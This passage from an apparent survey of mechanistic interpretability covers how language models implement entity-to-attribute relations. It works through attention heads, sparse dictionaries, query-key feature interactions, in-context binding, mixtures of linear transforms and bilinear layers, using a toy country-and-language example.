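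Attention layers read out the answer more often than MLP layers did. For 68 percent of the facts in GPT-2, the update from at least one attention layer had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31 percent for MLP layers. The answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000, so the heads did more than pass on the most prominent attribute. The low rank is still compatible with property read-out, because a vector can contain lang(Spanish) without pointing strongly toward the output token "Spanish".

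### Subject heads and relation heads

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that Pythia-2.8b implements relations in a more distributed way than the simplest option, which would be a single head that attends to the subject and applies the right map. They used 106 prompts covering ten relations and calculated how much each head directly raised the score of each possible answer. Since a head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, they could divide its contribution between the subject and the relation words.

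*Subject heads* get their contribution almost entirely from the subject. One of them promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country. *Relation heads* draw on the words for the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, largely regardless of the subject. *Mixed heads* do both. The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary (a head counts as a subject head if more than ten times as much of its contribution comes from the subject as from the relation), but all three kinds matter. Excluding several components that suppressed the correct answer, subject heads supplied 18 percent of its score, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLP layers 30 percent. For questions about countries, deleting the relation heads' direct contribution multiplied the model's loss by about eight, and deleting the subject heads' multiplied it by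 three and a half.

This is the additive selection described earlier, but here its parts can be identified. The relation heads act as the constant b in a linear relational embedding, while the subject heads supply something like W s that isn't specific to the question. Chughtai and colleagues applied the output-value matrices of subject heads directly to subject vectors. One head gave "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum and "India" for the Taj Mahal. A head for sports gave "tennis" for Roger Federer and "fight" for the Colosseum. These matrices look like the property extractors that Christ and colleagues inferred from fitted maps.

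The evidence is mixed on whether the relation changes how attention heads read the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of subject heads whose attention depended on the question in an interpretable way, and considered this mechanism relatively unimportant. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found a large effect in four newer models of seven to eight billion parameters. Their prompts gave five solved examples, then an incomplete sentence of the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They selected the 10 percent of heads for which replacing the relation changed attention to the subject the most, relative to replacing the year. On held-out facts, removing only what these heads carried from the subject to the last token changed the model's top answer in 52 to 67 percent of cases, compared with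 8 to 12 percent for random heads with similar contributions.

So in these models the relation influences which heads read the subject, and those heads matter for the answer. The experiment does not establish that each relation has its own heads, or what their output-value matrices compute. The two studies differ in models, prompts and facts, but model size may be part of the explanation. In Pythia-6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that favoured the correct sport for each player although it attended only to the words for the relation. When they stopped those words from attending to the subject, the preference disappeared. The subject's attributes had evidently reached the relation's tokens earlier, so the two kinds of head are not clearly distinct.

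Niwa and colleagues also give reason to doubt that a subject's vector is a fixed list of attributes. Replacing Ronaldo's vector for one year with his vector for another raised the score of his team in the second year, lowered the score of his team in the first, and left the scores of his other teams about the same. Adding a general "year" vector, estimated from other people, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect. The model therefore seems to compute much of the answer to "whom did he play for in 2010" at the subject, before it reaches the verb.

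A dictionary that only has to mark the relation has an easier task. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to tell five relations apart at the position just before the object. In four models with one to eight billion parameters, probes that used the separate contributions of all heads were 90 to 91 percent accurate. When the probes used only what the heads carried from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to about 65 percent (guessing would give 20 percent). Most of the evidence about which relation applies therefore comes from other tokens, as expected if relation heads supply it.

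### Reading relations from a head's weights

One can also look for relations in W_OV without running the model. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) multiplies the matrix by the model's input embeddings on one side and its output directions on the other, which gives a score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. For "country to capital", the paper measures the share of known pairs in which the capital is among the 10 tokens the head promotes most for that country (25 in Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary). The paper counts a head as implementing the relation if this share is at least 15 percent.

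To test these readings, they switched off the highest-scoring heads, up to 150 of them in Pythia 12B, and asked the model questions about the relation. They compared this with switching off equally many random heads, and with the model's accuracy on other relations:

| Relation | Accuracy, all heads on | Random heads off | Relation's heads off | Other relations, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
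| Capital of a country | 97% | 95% | 0% | 89% → 90% |
| Language of a country | 100% | 96% | 8% | 89% → 89% |
| Comparative of an adjective | 91% | 82% | 20% | 92% → 63% |
| Category of an object | 78% | 68% | 39% | 90% → 87% |

The results for capitals and languages are striking, but Elhelo and Geva chose comparison relations that shared fewer than 15 percent of the heads in question, so some of the specificity comes from that choice. The effect was often smaller in Llama-3.1.

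Finding Paris among the top tokens for France does not show whether the matrix contains a general map or a list of pairs. With a threshold of 15 percent, a head can also count as implementing a relation while missing most of its pairs. Elhelo and Geva found that many heads carry a relation to different degrees and that a single head often carries several unrelated relations, so heads are poor units for describing relations for much the same reason that neurons are poor units for describing concepts. The method also leaves out W_QK, so it cannot explain when a head applies the relations in its weights.

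### A sparse dictionary of heads

He and colleagues call this mixing of functions attention superposition and try to undo it with a dictionary whose elements are themselves small attention heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a replacement for a whole attention layer, which they call low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. Each Lorsa head h reads one direction v_h and writes one direction w_h:

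z_h(q) = Σ α_h(q, k) (v_h · x_k), output = Σ z_h(q) w_h

The first sum runs over positions, and the second over the few heads with the largest z at that token. The output-value matrix of a Lorsa head is thus w_h v_hᵀ, which has rank one. A Lorsa head resembles a transcoder latent, except that it can read from one token and write to another. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the team replaced the 32 attention heads with about 32,000 Lorsa heads, of which 128 are active per token.

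A single Lorsa head cannot represent "official language of", because it always writes the same direction. In the toy example, W_lang would split into two Lorsa heads, one from lang(French) to ans(French) and one from lang(Spanish) to ans(Spanish). Both need the same query-key matrix, which matches ask(language) with countries. Lorsa allows this because, in Llama, each group of 128 heads shares one query-key matrix. The shared matrix reads the request once for the whole group, whereas each of the five toy transcoder latents had to read it separately. Such a group could be a complete relation operator, with the shared matrix as its gate.

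That is possible but has not been shown. The team first tried giving each head a smaller query-key matrix, but performance dropped, so they introduced sharing to save parameters instead. Heads in a group often have related functions, but some groups have no clear theme. The main experiments concern known behaviours such as copying names and continuing number sequences, not relations like country to capital.

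Arithmetic is the closest case they examine. For "36 + 62 =", three Lorsa heads bring information about the first number to the last token. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4 to 6 and one for numbers ending in 6 to 8, and only 36 satisfies all three. These heads move the inputs, and other parts of the model do the addition. The work shows that a sparse dictionary can break up attention without becoming harder to interpret. In an automated test of how well descriptions of heads matched their activity, Lorsa scored higher than SAEs of the same size in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the rest. About a quarter of the learned heads drew on several of the model's original heads. However, most of the Lorsa heads were inactive, and the team's early attempts to find heads that work together through their queries and keys failed.

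The multitoken transcoder, described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, gives each feature its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns instead of learning new query-key matrices. It describes what moves between tokens but doesn't explain why. Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that further training GPT-2 for sparse attention reduced the number of heads needed to account for 90 percent of the attribution between two features by a factor of 3.4 on average.

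### Which features make a head attend

The attribution graphs of Lindsey and colleagues treated attention patterns as fixed, so they could show that a head carried information from one token to another but not why it attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap with SAE features. If the query's activation is a sum of features uᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the key's is a sum of features vⱼ with strengths bⱼ, the score becomes

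score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ), summed over all i and j

plus terms for biases and for what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Each term says how much one pair of features contributed to the score. (Splitting W_QK itself into parameter components is an alternative that does not start from SAE features.) Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to a link between two features, using the features' directions, W_OV and the attention weight.

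One of their examples comes close to a relation operator. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand", and a limited set of attention heads links features for "small" to features for "large". On the query side, these heads respond to features for "opposite". When the team suppressed those features, the model began to answer with French synonyms of "small". The "opposite" features thus control attention, and W_OV seems to convert "small" to "large". Evidence that W_OV is a general map between opposites would require the same heads to take "hot" to "cold" and "fast" to "slow" as well, including pairs not used to identify the heads.

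A second example shows that a relation can be present in W_QK instead. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set when they clash. When they replaced "yellow" with "red" in the query-side input of these heads alone, the answer flipped to no. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

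The same matrix W can serve as an operator, which maps a subject s to W s, or as a test, which takes a subject s and a proposed object o and returns oᵀ W s. This score is large if o resembles W s. A model could therefore recognise a correct answer without producing it, and a search for latents that write the answer would find nothing. In this case, the heads seem to check whether two tokens have compatible properties, with the facts about bananas already in the features. W_QK is probably not specific to colours, because the same heads also distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

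These cases were examined by hand on single prompts, and one pair of features rarely dominates the sum. For "Aunt Mary Sue", at least two independent interactions contributed, one involving the name "Mary" and one involving names of aunts and uncles. This may be why Lorsa performed worse with smaller query-key matrices. The sums also explain attention scores rather than attention weights, which depend on the scores of all the other tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for groups of directions instead of pairs. It compares queries and keys that share a property with those that differ in it, and finds low-dimensional query-key subspaces for semantic categories and for the kind of binding described next.

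### Relations that exist only in the prompt

A model cannot have stored in its weights that Ann lives in Peru if Ann is a character in the prompt. Given "Ann lives in Peru and Bo lives in France", it has to link each name to the right country for as long as the text lasts. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do this with binding identifiers. In the simplest version, the identifier is a vector added to both members of a pair:

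Ann + tag₁, Peru + tag₁, Bo + tag₂, France + tag₂

The model identifies where Ann lives by retrieving the country that has her tag. An attention head could do this with a query-key matrix that matches tag₁ with tag₁ and tag₂ with tag₂, and an output-value matrix that copies countries. Under this hypothesis, swapping the activations of "Peru" and "France" should move each country's tag with it, so the model should still place Ann in Peru. Feng and Steinhardt report this result.

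Tags have no meaning of their own. A latent for tag₁ would be active on Ann and Peru here, and on a cup and the colour blue in another text, so someone inspecting its examples might label it "first pair mentioned". It doesn't mark "lives in" or lead from Ann to Peru. Yet the mechanism handles names that the model has never seen, which a lookup table in the weights can't do. Two tokens are linked by having the same tag, so a dictionary that describes each token separately will show the tags but not how they link tokens.

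A probe that fails to find the country at "Ann" also doesn't show that the activation there plays no part in retrieving it. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that this activation cannot contain "Peru", because the model has not read that word yet. It can, however, contain an address that a later token associates with Peru.

Later work supports the idea of an address but finds more than one kind. According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a 2024 study located a low-dimensional subspace that encodes the order in which entities appear, and changing an entity's activation along it made the model bind the entity to a different attribute. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Retrieval by position worked well for entities near the beginning or end of the context but was unreliable in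 the middle. There, the models relied more on a lexical mechanism, which finds the answer through the word bound to it (such as "Ann"), and a reflexive one, which points directly to the answer.

Tags alone also cannot handle every stated relation. If the text adds that Ann works in France, both countries carry her tag, and matching it no longer determines where she lives. The model also needs to distinguish "lives in" from "works in", so a full description would have to combine binding with a relation marker.

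## What if each dictionary element is a linear map?

SAE latents, transcoder latents and Lorsa heads each write a single direction, so a relation with many answers needs many of them. The most direct change is to keep the sparse gate but let each latent multiply the input by a matrix:

y ≈ Σ g_t(x) U_t V_t x, summed over the latents t

The scalar gate g_t(x) is zero on most inputs. V_t reads r directions of the input and U_t writes r directions of the output, so U_t V_t is a d × d matrix of rank at most r.

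With r = 1, V_t is a single row e_t and U_t is a single column d_t, so the latent contributes g_t(x) (e_t · x) d_t. If the gate is 1 when e_t · x is positive and 0 otherwise, this equals ReLU(e_t · x) d_t, which is a transcoder latent. An extra entry of x, fixed at 1, supplies the bias. The new form therefore generalizes the transcoder by letting a latent read and write several directions and letting its gate depend on something other than those directions.

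### Two latents for five countries

In the toy example, suppose one latent has the gate ask(language) · x and the matrix W_lang. For Peru + ask(language), the gate is 1 and the latent outputs ans(Spanish). A second latent does the same for continents with ask(continent) and W_cont. If the model used the same direction for "French-speaking" and for the answer "French", W_lang would copy the language part of the country's vector.

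These two latents contain as many read and write directions as the five transcoder latents (two pairs for languages and three for continents), plus two gates. This reduces the number of units but not the number of parameters. The advantage is that a single latent now represents "official language of" and reads the request once for all languages.

Nothing in the formula forces this division of labour, though. The gate could instead open for a country, while the matrix reads the question:

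T_France = ans(French) ask(language)ᵀ + ans(Europe) ask(continent)ᵀ

| Kind of latent | Gate opens for | Latents needed | Answer for Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | One country with one question | 8 | None |
| Transcoder | One attribute with one question | 5 | Correct |
| Matrix | One country | 4 | None |
| Matrix | One question | 2 | Correct |

A latent gated by the question may still hold the wrong matrix. W_table, the lookup table for the four training countries, has rank two, just like W_lang, so we couldn't tell from the gate or the rank that W_table fails on Peru.

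### Dictionaries of image transformations

Researchers who work on images built dictionaries of operators long before anyone applied the idea to language models. Culpepper and Olshausen (2009), in *Learning transport operators for image manifolds*, described how one video frame x₀ turns into a later one x₁:

x₁ ≈ exp(c₁Ψ₁ + … + c_MΨ_M) x₀

Each Ψ is a learned matrix, and a sparsity penalty keeps most of the coefficients c near zero. The matrix exponential applies a tiny change repeatedly, so the coefficient determines how far the transformation goes. On the circle of ten digits, a single Ψ that generates rotations would represent every "plus k" relation, with a coefficient of 108 degrees for "plus 3" and 216 degrees for "plus 6".

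Culpepper and Olshausen trained nine operators on pairs of nearby points on a sphere. Six shrank to almost nothing, and the paths of the remaining three traced out the sphere. On small patches of video filmed from a moving aircraft, the strongest of 16 operators shifted the image in the main direction of motion. When they used the operators to extrapolate five frames ahead in a second video, the signal-to-noise ratio was 7, against 1 for assuming that nothing moves. They contrast their method with earlier ones that always had to refer back to their training points, and so worked as lookup tables.

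The operators do not generalize to all inputs. A shift operator learned from natural images does not properly shift random noise, which has a very different mix of fine and coarse detail. Similarly, a map from countries to languages could work on every country but fail on companies.

Roland Memisevic's web page *Learning relational dictionaries* presents a related approach, in which one set of hidden units models two images at once. The images and hidden units interact multiplicatively, so each hidden unit k has its own matrix W_k, and its interaction with images x and y is proportional to xᵀ W_k y. The unit can then represent how the images are related, such as by a shift, instead of what they show. Here the matrix is used to test a proposed pair, as the query-key matrix was in the banana example.

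Both methods choose the coefficients using the input and the output, but a language model has to select the map from the input alone, so the gate is a much more important part of the problem.

### A sparse code for relation matrices

Takahashi, Tian and Inui (2018), in *Interpretable and Compositional Relation Learning by Joint Training with an Autoencoder*, applied a sparse code to relations themselves. They used knowledge bases, which are collections of triples, rather than a language model. Their system gives each entity a vector of 256 numbers and each relation r a 256 × 256 matrix M_r. It scores a triple by exp(uᵀ M_r v), where u and v are the vectors of the first and second entities.

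While the matrices are still learning, an autoencoder compresses each one to 16 numbers and reconstructs it:

code = ReLU(A m_r), m_r ≈ B × code

where m_r is M_r written out as one long vector. Each column of B, folded back into a square, is itself a 256 × 256 matrix. The system thus describes every relation as a weighted sum of 16 shared matrices, much like the tensor network that compresses 47 relation maps, except that here the weights are sparse.

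For 237 relations from the knowledge base Freebase, most codes had only two or three large entries. One entry was large for relations about currency and another for relations about films, and both were large for "currency of a film's budget". This kind of grouping did not seem to depend on the random starting point.

The code seems to record what a relation is about more than what its map does. The relations "producer of a film" and "writer of a film" have almost identical codes (cosine similarity 0.973), so someone who inspected only the codes would take them for the same relation, but their matrices have a similarity of only 0.338. The system does not require a matrix to equal its reconstruction, so the difference between writing a film and producing it can lie in the part that the code leaves out.

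It is also unclear how dictionary elements should combine. In the film-budget example, the code is a *sum* of a film part and a currency part. But one can also find the currency of a film's budget by going from the film to its country and then from the country to its currency, which corresponds to a *product* of matrices. Takahashi and colleagues collected 154 such chains and ranked all relation matrices by their similarity to each chain's product. The matrix for the combined relation ranked 130th on average with the autoencoder, 150th without it, and 181st when a random matrix replaced the second step. The products therefore carry a little information about the combined relation.

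The matrices generalised to facts outside the training set. For 52.3 percent of these facts, the correct entity was among the ten with the highest scores. The figure was the same without the autoencoder, so the sparse code helped to interpret the relations but hardly changed how well the maps worked. If the autoencoder was updated too often during training, all the relation matrices collapsed into one cluster.

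### Sparse mixtures in language models

Anthropic's version for language models replaces an MLP layer with a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was partly a response to the lookup-table features that transcoders had produced in the group's own work on addition. Other work suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so one simple transformation could replace many such features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this a shift from extracting features to extracting transformations, and gives modular addition as an example.

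A MOLT uses the formula at the start of this section with the gate

g_t(x) = φ(e_t · x − b_t)

where φ is an activation function. Training asks the MOLT to reproduce the MLP's output and charges each active transform its gate value times the Frobenius norm of its matrix (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).

The best results came from a mixture of ranks. For every transform of rank 512, the team used two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32. The average rank is about 83, so a MOLT with as many parameters as the largest transcoder in the comparison, which had ten million latents, would have only about 120,000 transforms.

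On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, MOLTs reconstructed the MLP's output much better than transcoders with the same number of parameters and active units. The smallest MOLTs outperformed transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation.

The team also compared Jacobians in a smaller, 18-layer model to test whether each replacement responds to small changes in its input as the real layer does. The MOLT's Jacobian matched the MLP's substantially better than the transcoders' did, and the transcoders' match seemed to get worse as they grew. This comparison matters more for relations than reconstruction error does, because Hernandez and colleagues derived their relation operators from Jacobians.

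*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin, 2026) examines 13 openly available transcoders and may help explain their poor match. In late layers, more than half of the active latents closely copy single MLP neurons. The other latents vary more between training runs and do not match the MLP's Jacobian. So when a transcoder latent reads "French-speaking" and writes "French", the MLP itself may not connect the two in that way.

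However, the comparison at equal numbers of active units favours MOLTs, because one active transform of rank 512 counts as a single unit even though it can read from and write to as many directions as 512 transcoder latents. MOLTs and transcoders with the same total number of parameters therefore use different numbers of them on a given token. The MOLT's account of a computation is simpler to the extent that a person can understand a transform as one thing.

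### Many experts with one shared matrix

Giving tens of thousands of latents a full matrix each would be far too expensive. For the 86,015 units that Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, used on one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, it would take 2.16 trillion parameters. MOLTs avoid this cost by limiting the rank. The Mixture of Decoders (MxD), which Oldfield and colleagues developed at about the same time, avoids it by sharing. Each unit, called an expert, has the matrix

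W_n = D diag(c_n)

where all experts share D, and the vector c_n rescales each coordinate of the output. The layer's output is

y = Σ a_n W_nᵀ z

with only the K largest gate values a_n different from zero. If c_n contains no zeros, W_n has the same rank as D, and in the trained experts the rank was indeed close to the maximum.

Oldfield and colleagues trained MxDs to reproduce MLP outputs in four models with up to three billion parameters. Each MxD had about as many parameters as the transcoder it was compared with. When they put the replacements into the models, the MxDs preserved the models' predictions better than transcoders at every level of sparsity they tried. At the smallest K, the reconstruction error was up to ten times lower. MxDs also did better than skip transcoders, which add one always-active matrix to an ordinary transcoder.

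The design has two drawbacks for relations. The first is that each expert is linear in z, which is the output of a dense, nonlinear encoder, not the layer's input. An expert therefore isn't a linear map from the subject's vector to an attribute.

Second, the experts can differ only in how they rescale coordinates, and the sum of several active experts is still the shared matrix followed by one rescaling. To answer questions about both languages and continents, the shared matrix would have to produce both answers, and the experts would then amplify one and weaken the other. This works cleanly only if the two kinds of answer occupy different coordinates, which is unlikely under superposition. An expert without zeros in c_n also cannot discard anything that the other experts keep, whereas W_lang has to discard the continent. The nonlinear encoder could do some of this selection, but then the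 expert's matrix would no longer contain the relation.

### What the learned transforms do

Interpreting a transform requires explaining both when its gate opens and what its matrix does. Explaining when the gate opens is about as easy as it is for a transcoder. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found one high-rank transform that is active on full stops and another that is active on Spanish text. Higher-rank transforms are generally active more often.

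The matrix is harder to interpret. The team trained SAEs before and after the MOLT layer and calculated how strongly each transform connects each earlier feature to each later one. This is the right calculation for finding a relation, because a transform for "official language of" should connect Senegal's attributes to French and Mexico's to Spanish. But the team found the results difficult to understand, probably because of the same interference that affects virtual weights between transcoder latents.

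They had more success with attribution graphs, where they could label each link between two features with the transform that carried it on a given prompt. In one link, a "France" feature feeds a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform. The link expresses "capital of", but the subject gates the transform, so the transform resembles T_France more than W_lang. The team lists this transform among those whose role seems redundant, because its gate repeats what the input feature already indicates. Many other links pass through transforms for words such as "is".

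The tests of MxD experts mostly concern the gates. Oldfield and colleagues checked whether single gate values could identify a text's topic, its language or a person's profession, and found them competitive with transcoder latents. An expert that passes such a test is a marker for the property tested. They also steered models by amplifying single experts, and asked two language models to judge whether the resulting texts shared a theme and remained fluent. The experts were again competitive, but a shared theme is little evidence that a matrix maps different subjects to different answers.

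No one seems to have shown that a MOLT transform or an MxD expert computes one entity-to-attribute relation for many entities, including some that weren't used to find the transform or expert.

An experiment on another architecture shows how one could separate the gate from the map. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, trained language models whose feedforward layers consist of rank-one linear maps. A separate network selects eight of these maps at a time in each of several parallel channels, and the layers have no other nonlinearity. For a four-layer model trained on children's stories, Schug collected simple facts of the form "The turtle was slow". Schug then ran the model on one noun while forcing the layers to use the gates from another noun.

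Exchanging the gates of two nouns moved the model's preference moderately toward the other noun's adjective, more so at the noun itself than at the final word. The swap would have had little effect if the gates only selected a general operation and the input supplied the noun. So part of the fact lies in which maps the gates select for each noun, which is closer to a lookup table than to a shared operator. The experiment is weaker evidence about how a model answers a question, because at the noun the model has not yet processed what follows. Swapping the gates between two countries, and then between two questions, would help distinguish the designs in the toy example.

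### How the rank and the penalty shape the result

A matrix can hold much more than a single direction can, including unrelated operations. For example, a single transform gated by "this is a country" could contain W_lang + W_cont, with a constant added elsewhere selecting French or Europe, as in additive selection. Its gate would have a clear label, but that label would not identify either relation. A transform of rank 512 that is active on all Spanish text presumably contains many separate operations.

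Low rank limits this mixing, and Lindsey, Chen and colleagues suspect that it encourages transforms with narrower, more interpretable roles. But when Oldfield and colleagues restricted the experts' rank, the layers reproduced the original model noticeably less well as the rank fell, though still better than transcoders. Full rank may not be desirable for a relation either, because the edits of Hernandez and colleagues needed only a small fraction of the directions. A method that fixes the ranks in advance may split a relation that needs 200 directions into several transforms of rank 64, and merge several relations that need 20 directions each into one transform.

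The sparsity penalty favors a separate transform for each country, as long as there are enough transforms. With orthonormal directions, W_lang for a hundred languages has a Frobenius norm of 10, while a France transform that covers ten questions has a norm of the square root of 10, or about 3.2. Since the penalty applies only to active transforms, using separate country transforms gives a lower penalty on every token. A single transform for the whole relation becomes a better option when transforms are scarce. The same trade-off applied to SAE latents in the toy example.

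Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, raise a more basic objection to both transcoders and mixtures of linear transforms. These replacements have a different mathematical form from the network, so it is hard to relate what they describe to the weights that do the computing. A MOLT could contain a perfect W_lang even if the MLP computed the same answers in another way. The close match between Jacobians makes this less likely, but the match is averaged over many inputs and does not test any particular relation.

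## What do bilinear layers and quadratic features add?

A bilinear layer needs no replacement such as a transcoder or a mixture of linear transforms, because simple algebra turns its own weights into an exact list of products between input features. Many current models come close to having such layers. Their MLPs are gated linear units, which compute

y = P ((W x) ⊙ σ(V x))

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, σ is a nonlinear function, and P maps the result back to the size of an activation. A bilinear layer simply leaves out σ:

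y = P ((W x) ⊙ (V x))

### From two matrices to one tensor

Each hidden unit of a bilinear layer takes two readings of the input, one with a row of W and one with a row of V, and multiplies them. Every output is therefore a weighted sum of products xᵢxⱼ. For an output direction u, the weights of these products form a d × d matrix Q:

u · y = xᵀ Q x

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, call Q an interaction matrix because its entry in row i and column j measures how strongly inputs i and j jointly drive u. Stacking the interaction matrices for all output coordinates gives a third-order tensor, which has one index for the output and two for the input.

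Because xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, only the symmetric part of Q affects the output, and Q can be replaced by (Q + Qᵀ)/2. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ and perpendicular eigenvectors q of length one, so

xᵀ Q x = λ₁(q₁ · x)² + λ₂(q₂ · x)² + …

The formula is exact for every input, including inputs that no dataset contains. Pearce and colleagues see this as its main advantage. They object that sparse dictionaries "only describe which features are present, not how they are formed", and that earlier attempts to connect the features relied on gradients or on a sample of text.

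### Fixing the request gives an operator

Suppose that attention has brought the subject's vector s and a request r to the same position, so that x = s + r. Multiplying out gives

(s + r)ᵀ Q (s + r) = sᵀ Q s + 2 rᵀ Q s + rᵀ Q r

The first term depends only on the subject and the last only on the request. The middle term is linear in s as soon as r is fixed. Doing the same for all output directions at once gives

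y(s + r) = A_r s + y(r) + y(s), with A_r = P (diag(W r) V + diag(V r) W)

where diag(·) places a vector's entries on the diagonal of a matrix. A_r and y(r) play the roles of W and b in a linear relational embedding, and y(s) is the same whatever the question. The layer thus contains a relation operator for every possible request. A request selects its operator by rescaling the hidden units, a little like the gated matrices of the previous section but without a separate gate.

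A_r also depends linearly on r, so the operator for a mixture of two requests is the same mixture of their operators. The tensor network that Christ and colleagues fitted to 47 relations has this form. Passing the relation's embedding through a small nonlinear network first consistently made their results worse, which mildly supports the linear version. But they fitted their tensor to correct answers from outside the model, so its success does not show that GPT-J's weights contain a similar tensor.

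In the toy example, take the output direction ans(French), and write a for lang(French) and r for ask(language). One hidden unit that multiplies the two readings is enough:

Q = (a rᵀ + r aᵀ)/2, so xᵀ Q x = (a · x)(r · x)

Since a and r are orthonormal, Q has just two nonzero eigenvalues. These are +1/2, with eigenvector (a + r)/√2, and −1/2, with eigenvector (a − r)/√2. The two terms cancel unless both the attribute and the request are present:

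| Input | a · x | r · x | Term from +1/2 | Term from −1/2 | Output along ans(French) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, language | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| France, continent | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Spain, language | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Spain, continent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five hidden units, one for each language and continent, fixing ask(language) turns the tensor into exactly W_lang, and fixing ask(continent) turns it into W_cont. The five transcoder latents needed a bias of −1.5 to do this. Multiplication needs no threshold, but it suppresses noise less well. If interference gives Spain a reading of 0.1 on lang(French), a question about Spain's language produces 0.1 of ans(French), whereas the thresholded latent would stay at zero. Two negative readings also multiply to a positive output.

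None of this guarantees that the operator is general. A layer that stores the lookup table W_table would pair ask(language) with id(France) + id(Senegal), and its Q for French would also have one positive and one negative eigenvalue (±0.71). The difference is in the directions of the eigenvectors, and applying A_r to the held-out Peru would reveal it.

The derivation also implies that a bilinear layer's Jacobian at s + r is A_s + A_r. Subtracting the Jacobians for two questions about the same subject cancels A_s and leaves A_r − A_r′, which should be identical for France, Peru and every other country. In an ordinary MLP, this difference could vary between subjects, and the amount of variation would measure how far the layer is from applying one map per relation.

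This analysis covers only a single layer. After two bilinear layers, the output contains products of up to four readings and is no longer linear in s when r is fixed. The maps that Hernandez and colleagues extracted span many layers, so the cross term does not explain why those maps are sometimes linear.

### A negation circuit

Pearce and colleagues did not look for factual relations. Their closest example comes from a six-layer, 33-million-parameter transformer that uses bilinear layers instead of the usual MLPs and was trained on simple children's stories. They trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of these layers and rewrote the tensor in terms of latents, so that each entry measures how strongly a pair of input latents drives one output latent.

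In layer 4, they found two output latents whose decoder columns point in almost opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.975). Both are active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't", but one promotes positive words like "good" and "safe", and the other promotes negative words like "bad" and "hurt". The strongest interactions behind the first latent resemble an AND gate. Input latents that promote negative words interact strongly with latents for negation, while neither kind interacts much with itself. The first latent therefore becomes active when both kinds of input latent are active together.

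The interaction matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66, as in the toy matrix for French. An estimate of the latent's activation from these two eigenvectors alone has a correlation of 0.66 with the true value, or 0.76 over the inputs where the latent is active.

If we treat "not" as the request and hold it fixed, we get a small operator that maps a lean toward bad words to a lean toward good ones. Both outputs lie on one line, so the operator only changes a sign. This is about the simplest possible relation, and we cannot tell from the analysis whether the same layer would take "hot" to "cold". Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the circuit, and their evidence for it is the structure of the weights and correlations, not an intervention. They did run a causal test on classifiers of handwritten digits. Adding a mask computed from a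 digit's eigenvectors made the classifier mistake other images for that digit far more often than adding a scrambled version of the mask did.

### How few eigenvectors are enough?

To see whether the negation latent is typical, Pearce and colleagues used a few eigenvectors to approximate each of many SAE latents in three bilinear language models, the largest with 335 million parameters. With one eigenvector, the approximation's correlation with the latent's activation averaged about 0.65. With two, it exceeded 0.75 for most latents. These correlations cover only inputs on which the latent is active, so they show that a few eigenvectors predict how strongly a latent responds, which is easier than predicting whether it responds at all.

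The result also depends on how long the SAE is trained. In the largest model, training the SAE for 16 times as long raised the mean correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although reconstruction improved by only about 10 percent. This may be because better-trained latents correspond more closely to what the layer computes. Someone using a hastily trained SAE would wrongly conclude that the layer has no simple structure.

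An answer can belong to several relations even when its interaction matrix has low rank. Suppose "French" answers questions about the language of a country and the language of a book, each with its own attribute direction. Its interaction matrix then has two eigenvalues of +1/2 and two of −1/2. Eigenvectors are not unique when eigenvalues are equal, so the decomposition may return mixtures of the country question and the book question. Pearce and colleagues expect a related problem whenever the rank is high, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular and meaningful features need not be. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) also warned about mixed meanings in *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of the work. Squaring a reading removes its sign, and in one eigenvector for the digit 1, the positive and negative sides corresponded to strokes with different slants.

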